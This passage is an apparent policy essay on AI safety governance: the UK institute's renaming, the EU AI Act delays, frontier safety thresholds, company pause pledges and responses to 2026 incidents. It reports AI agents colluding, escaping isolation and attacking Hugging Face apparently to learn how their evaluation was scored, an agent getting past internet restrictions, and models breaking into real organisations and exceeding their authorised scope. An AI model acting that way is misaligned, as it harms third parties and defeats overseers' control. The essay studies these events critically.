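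It is less clear whether the institute's work changed. Kyle told the Commons that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). But eWeek points out that in 2023 the government had said the institute would explore all the risks, including social harms. These accounts are compatible if the institute never did much about bias, in which case the government withdrew a promise in 2025 but stopped very little work.

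The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned". Kyle answered that his department was already dealing with bias, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He didn't say in his letter how much money the department was spending on bias. The organisers of the Bletchley summit had also left bias to other bodies.

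Along with the renaming, UK ministers announced a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The government therefore hoped to benefit economically from a company whose models its own institute tests. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute was part of the Cabinet Office and described its subject as "the risks posed by advanced AI".

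### What the House of Lords and the European Union put off

A year before the renaming, the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee endorsed something close to the distraction hypothesis. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) calls concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and says they must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities. The committee thought the government had moved too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes safety, and wanted it to give more attention to commercial opportunities and to near-term risks such as cyberattacks, disinformation and discrimination.

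The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, warned against missing opportunities out of "caution for far-off and improbable risks". Tom Whittaker quotes the remark in *Large language models and generative AI*, his commentary on the report. Her phrase describes the risks as both distant in time and unlikely.

The committee treated catastrophes short of extinction differently. It defined them as events that kill more than 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and cause damage worth tens of billions, and judged that they were unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out. It still wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, because nobody had agreed on what the warning signs would be, and it called relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms "naïve". Like Price, the members thought a disaster could be unlikely and still deserve work now, but they didn't apply that reasoning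 to extinction.

The inquiry set out to study a three-year period that ends early in 2027. After that, the forecast will no longer be grounds for reassurance.

The committee used two old traffic laws to show how hard it is to time a rule. An Act of 1865 required someone to walk in front of each motor vehicle with a red flag, a rule that became outdated. Seatbelts date from 1885, but British drivers didn't have to wear them until 1983. In the comparison with airbags, Littman warns only about rules that come before the technology. The seatbelt law came long after the technology, even though the harm from car crashes was already visible and didn't have to be predicted.

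The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses borrowers. Many of the duties for these systems were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law known as the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An applicant whom biased software turns down in the spring of 2027 will therefore lack protection that would have applied under the original timetable.

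The European Commission's main argument for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, and businesses had been asking for simpler rules. Neither reason concerned extinction. Critics of extinction talk can point out that the Act's duties for general-purpose models, including the most powerful ones, began on time in August 2025, while its rules on hiring software were delayed. But if missing standards caused the delay, removing the rules on frontier AI wouldn't have made the standards ready any sooner.

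The Omnibus also adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, so European legislators acted quickly on one present harm while postponing action on another. A fake nude picture of a schoolgirl is easy to imagine and has an obvious victim, whereas a rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software was involved.

### Duties that begin at the next capability

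Companies also put off duties by making them depend on what a model can do. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu, agreed to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models. The UK government announced that each framework would specify when a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. The companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the most extreme cases. The AGORA policy database entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the commitments as proposed but not enacted.

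An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three such policies and found the same steps in each. The company names a dangerous ability and tests its models for it, typically during training and before and after release. If a model has the ability, the company must protect the model from theft and make it harder to misuse. If the protection isn't good enough, the company must stop developing or releasing the model.

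Nobody has to do any of this for a model below the line. This may be a sensible way to phase in safeguards, since building them for abilities that no model has would waste money. A city that requires sprinklers only in tall buildings isn't denying that small buildings burn. A more suspicious view is that a company can always treat its next model as the dangerous one, and so keep promising safeguards without ever having to provide them.

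Adding safeguards in stages, even honestly, can fail if they take longer to build than the next ability takes to arrive. OpenAI has two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. It first treated a launch as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, and reached Critical about seven months later. A company that needed a year to build safeguards for Critical, and began only when it reached High, would have been about five months late.

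OpenAI has admitted that its current model crossed the line, which the suspicious view predicts a company will never do. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

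This is good evidence that thresholds are not only for show. It is weaker evidence that crossing one changes the pace, because OpenAI began to release Astra two days after the announcement. A supporter of staging can reply that a threshold is meant to bring in safeguards and succeeds if they work. Axios had reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the fairest test would compare what the company did with what the older rules required at the Critical level.

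Anthropic's record supports the suspicious view better. The company had pledged in its earlier policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). That condition is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic and the other 15 companies promised at Seoul.

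Anthropic objected to stopping unilaterally, so the change doesn't show that it no longer saw the danger as near. In August 2026 it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, though no pledge required it to. A company can evidently pause without a rule, but outsiders can't rely on it to do so, and they had some reason to rely on the old pledge.

### Rivals, users and testing partners

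Under its new condition, Anthropic's restraint depends on other companies. Suppose two companies are level, and each has a policy of pausing only if it is well ahead. Neither will pause, even if both think they should, and each can truthfully name the other as the reason. A company that is behind won't pause either. At most one company at a time can be obliged to pause, and it must decide for itself whether its lead is significant.

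Governments make the same argument about other countries. The Lords committee warned that Britain would fall behind its international competitors if it concentrated too much on safety, and worried about losing ground to states that don't share its values. American politicians say similar things about China. But China signed the voluntary texts at Bletchley and Delhi, though not the one ministers signed at Seoul. Those signatures are a reason to ask China whether it would accept limits before assuming that it would refuse, although they don't prove that it would accept them.

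*Discourses of climate delay*, by William Lamb and colleagues (2020), collects arguments of this type from people who accept that the climate is changing but argue for doing little about it. It sorts the arguments into four groups: making someone else responsible, offering solutions that change very little, stressing the downsides of action, and giving up. The first group includes the arguments that other countries emit more, that rivals will take advantage of anyone who cuts emissions, and that individual consumers are to blame.

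All three arguments have close counterparts in the debate about AI. "China would go ahead" is the argument about rivals, blaming the people who misuse a model resembles blaming consumers, and "Nobody can stop this technology" is a form of giving up. Lamb's team recognised that such arguments often start from legitimate concerns, so finding one in a company's policy doesn't show that the policy is wrong.

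The comparison is least reliable on the subject of rivals. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to warming, so a country that cuts its emissions reduces the harm whatever its neighbours do. One AI system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, which seems to make a single company's restraint pointless. The arithmetic is kinder to restraint than that. Suppose ten companies each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of one another. The total chance is

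1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3 percent

and if one company stops, it falls to

1 − 0.98^9, or 16.6 percent

A company that stops removes roughly its own share, much as a country would. The excuse works only if its customers and engineers move to a rival that then takes bigger risks, or if the company was the most careful of the ten. Anthropic would probably say both apply to it. Other companies can say the same, but they can't all be the most careful.

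The comparison with climate change also fails in other ways. Scientists agree that people are warming the planet, whereas AI experts' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe this century differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Asking for more evidence is therefore more reasonable with AI than with the climate. Individual users can also be more clearly to blame for harm from AI. A commuter with no bus service can hardly avoid burning petrol, but someone who uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners has chosen to do so and is guilty whatever the developer did.

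The developer may also be responsible, since it decided what the model would help with and who could use it. Kyle addressed both the user and the product, creating his criminal misuse team to deal with offenders and telling the institute to test the models themselves.

Responsibility can also pass to whoever set up a test. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In August, Meta pointed to a testing partner's misconfiguration. Such explanations may be accurate, but they are incomplete, because a misconfiguration explains how a model reached real systems and not why it did harm there. A company that hires a partner to run dangerous tests is also responsible for checking the partner's setup.

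### After the attack on Hugging Face

The most serious of these incidents happened between 11 and 13 July 2026, when attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that the attackers were probably a large group of its own agents, which it had been testing in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. To METR, the attack's main purpose seemed to be finding out how the evaluation scored the agents.

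Two years earlier, the ministers at Seoul had listed getting round safeguards among the ways a model might evade human oversight. They treated it as a possibility, and the thresholds they hoped to propose were partly meant to address it. After July 2026 it was no longer purely hypothetical, although the attack was very far from a catastrophe.

The main responses over the next two and a half months differed in how much they cost and how firmly they bound anyone.

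| Date in 2026 | Response | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it has halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training | Several weeks |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes an essay, and the company promises to admit outside evaluators | A pledge, which OpenAI says it will match |
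| By 25 September | OpenAI says it will pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they can use tools | Until it is confident that it has additional safeguards |
| 28 September | News reports say OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord at the White House | Voluntary |

The pauses are more than statements because a company that stops training loses time to its rivals and one that shelves a model loses sales. Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI might have shelved the model even without the July attack, but the attack had shown what an agent can do when it goes outside its scope.

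The first round of pauses did not fix the problem. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September another agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India attributes the September pause to that incident, while the Associated Press connects the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

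Rohin Shah expected people to learn from small failures before a large one. OpenAI did respond to the September incident faster than to the July one, and stopped the affected training run. How often such failures happened after training resumed would show whether OpenAI had learned to prevent them or only to notice them sooner.

Amodei's essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposes outside evaluators who work inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Coordination addresses the weakness in the February policy of his own company, Anthropic, because companies that agree to slow down together can pause without first being ahead. Anthropic could adopt only the first proposal on its own, and did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide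 slowdown wasn't necessary, so Anthropic's rivals had not agreed on the part of the plan that depended on them.

The accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. In 2024 the Lords committee had called it naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms, and the accord consists of such commitments with an auditor added. It gives nobody the power to stop a company from releasing a model that the auditor objects to.
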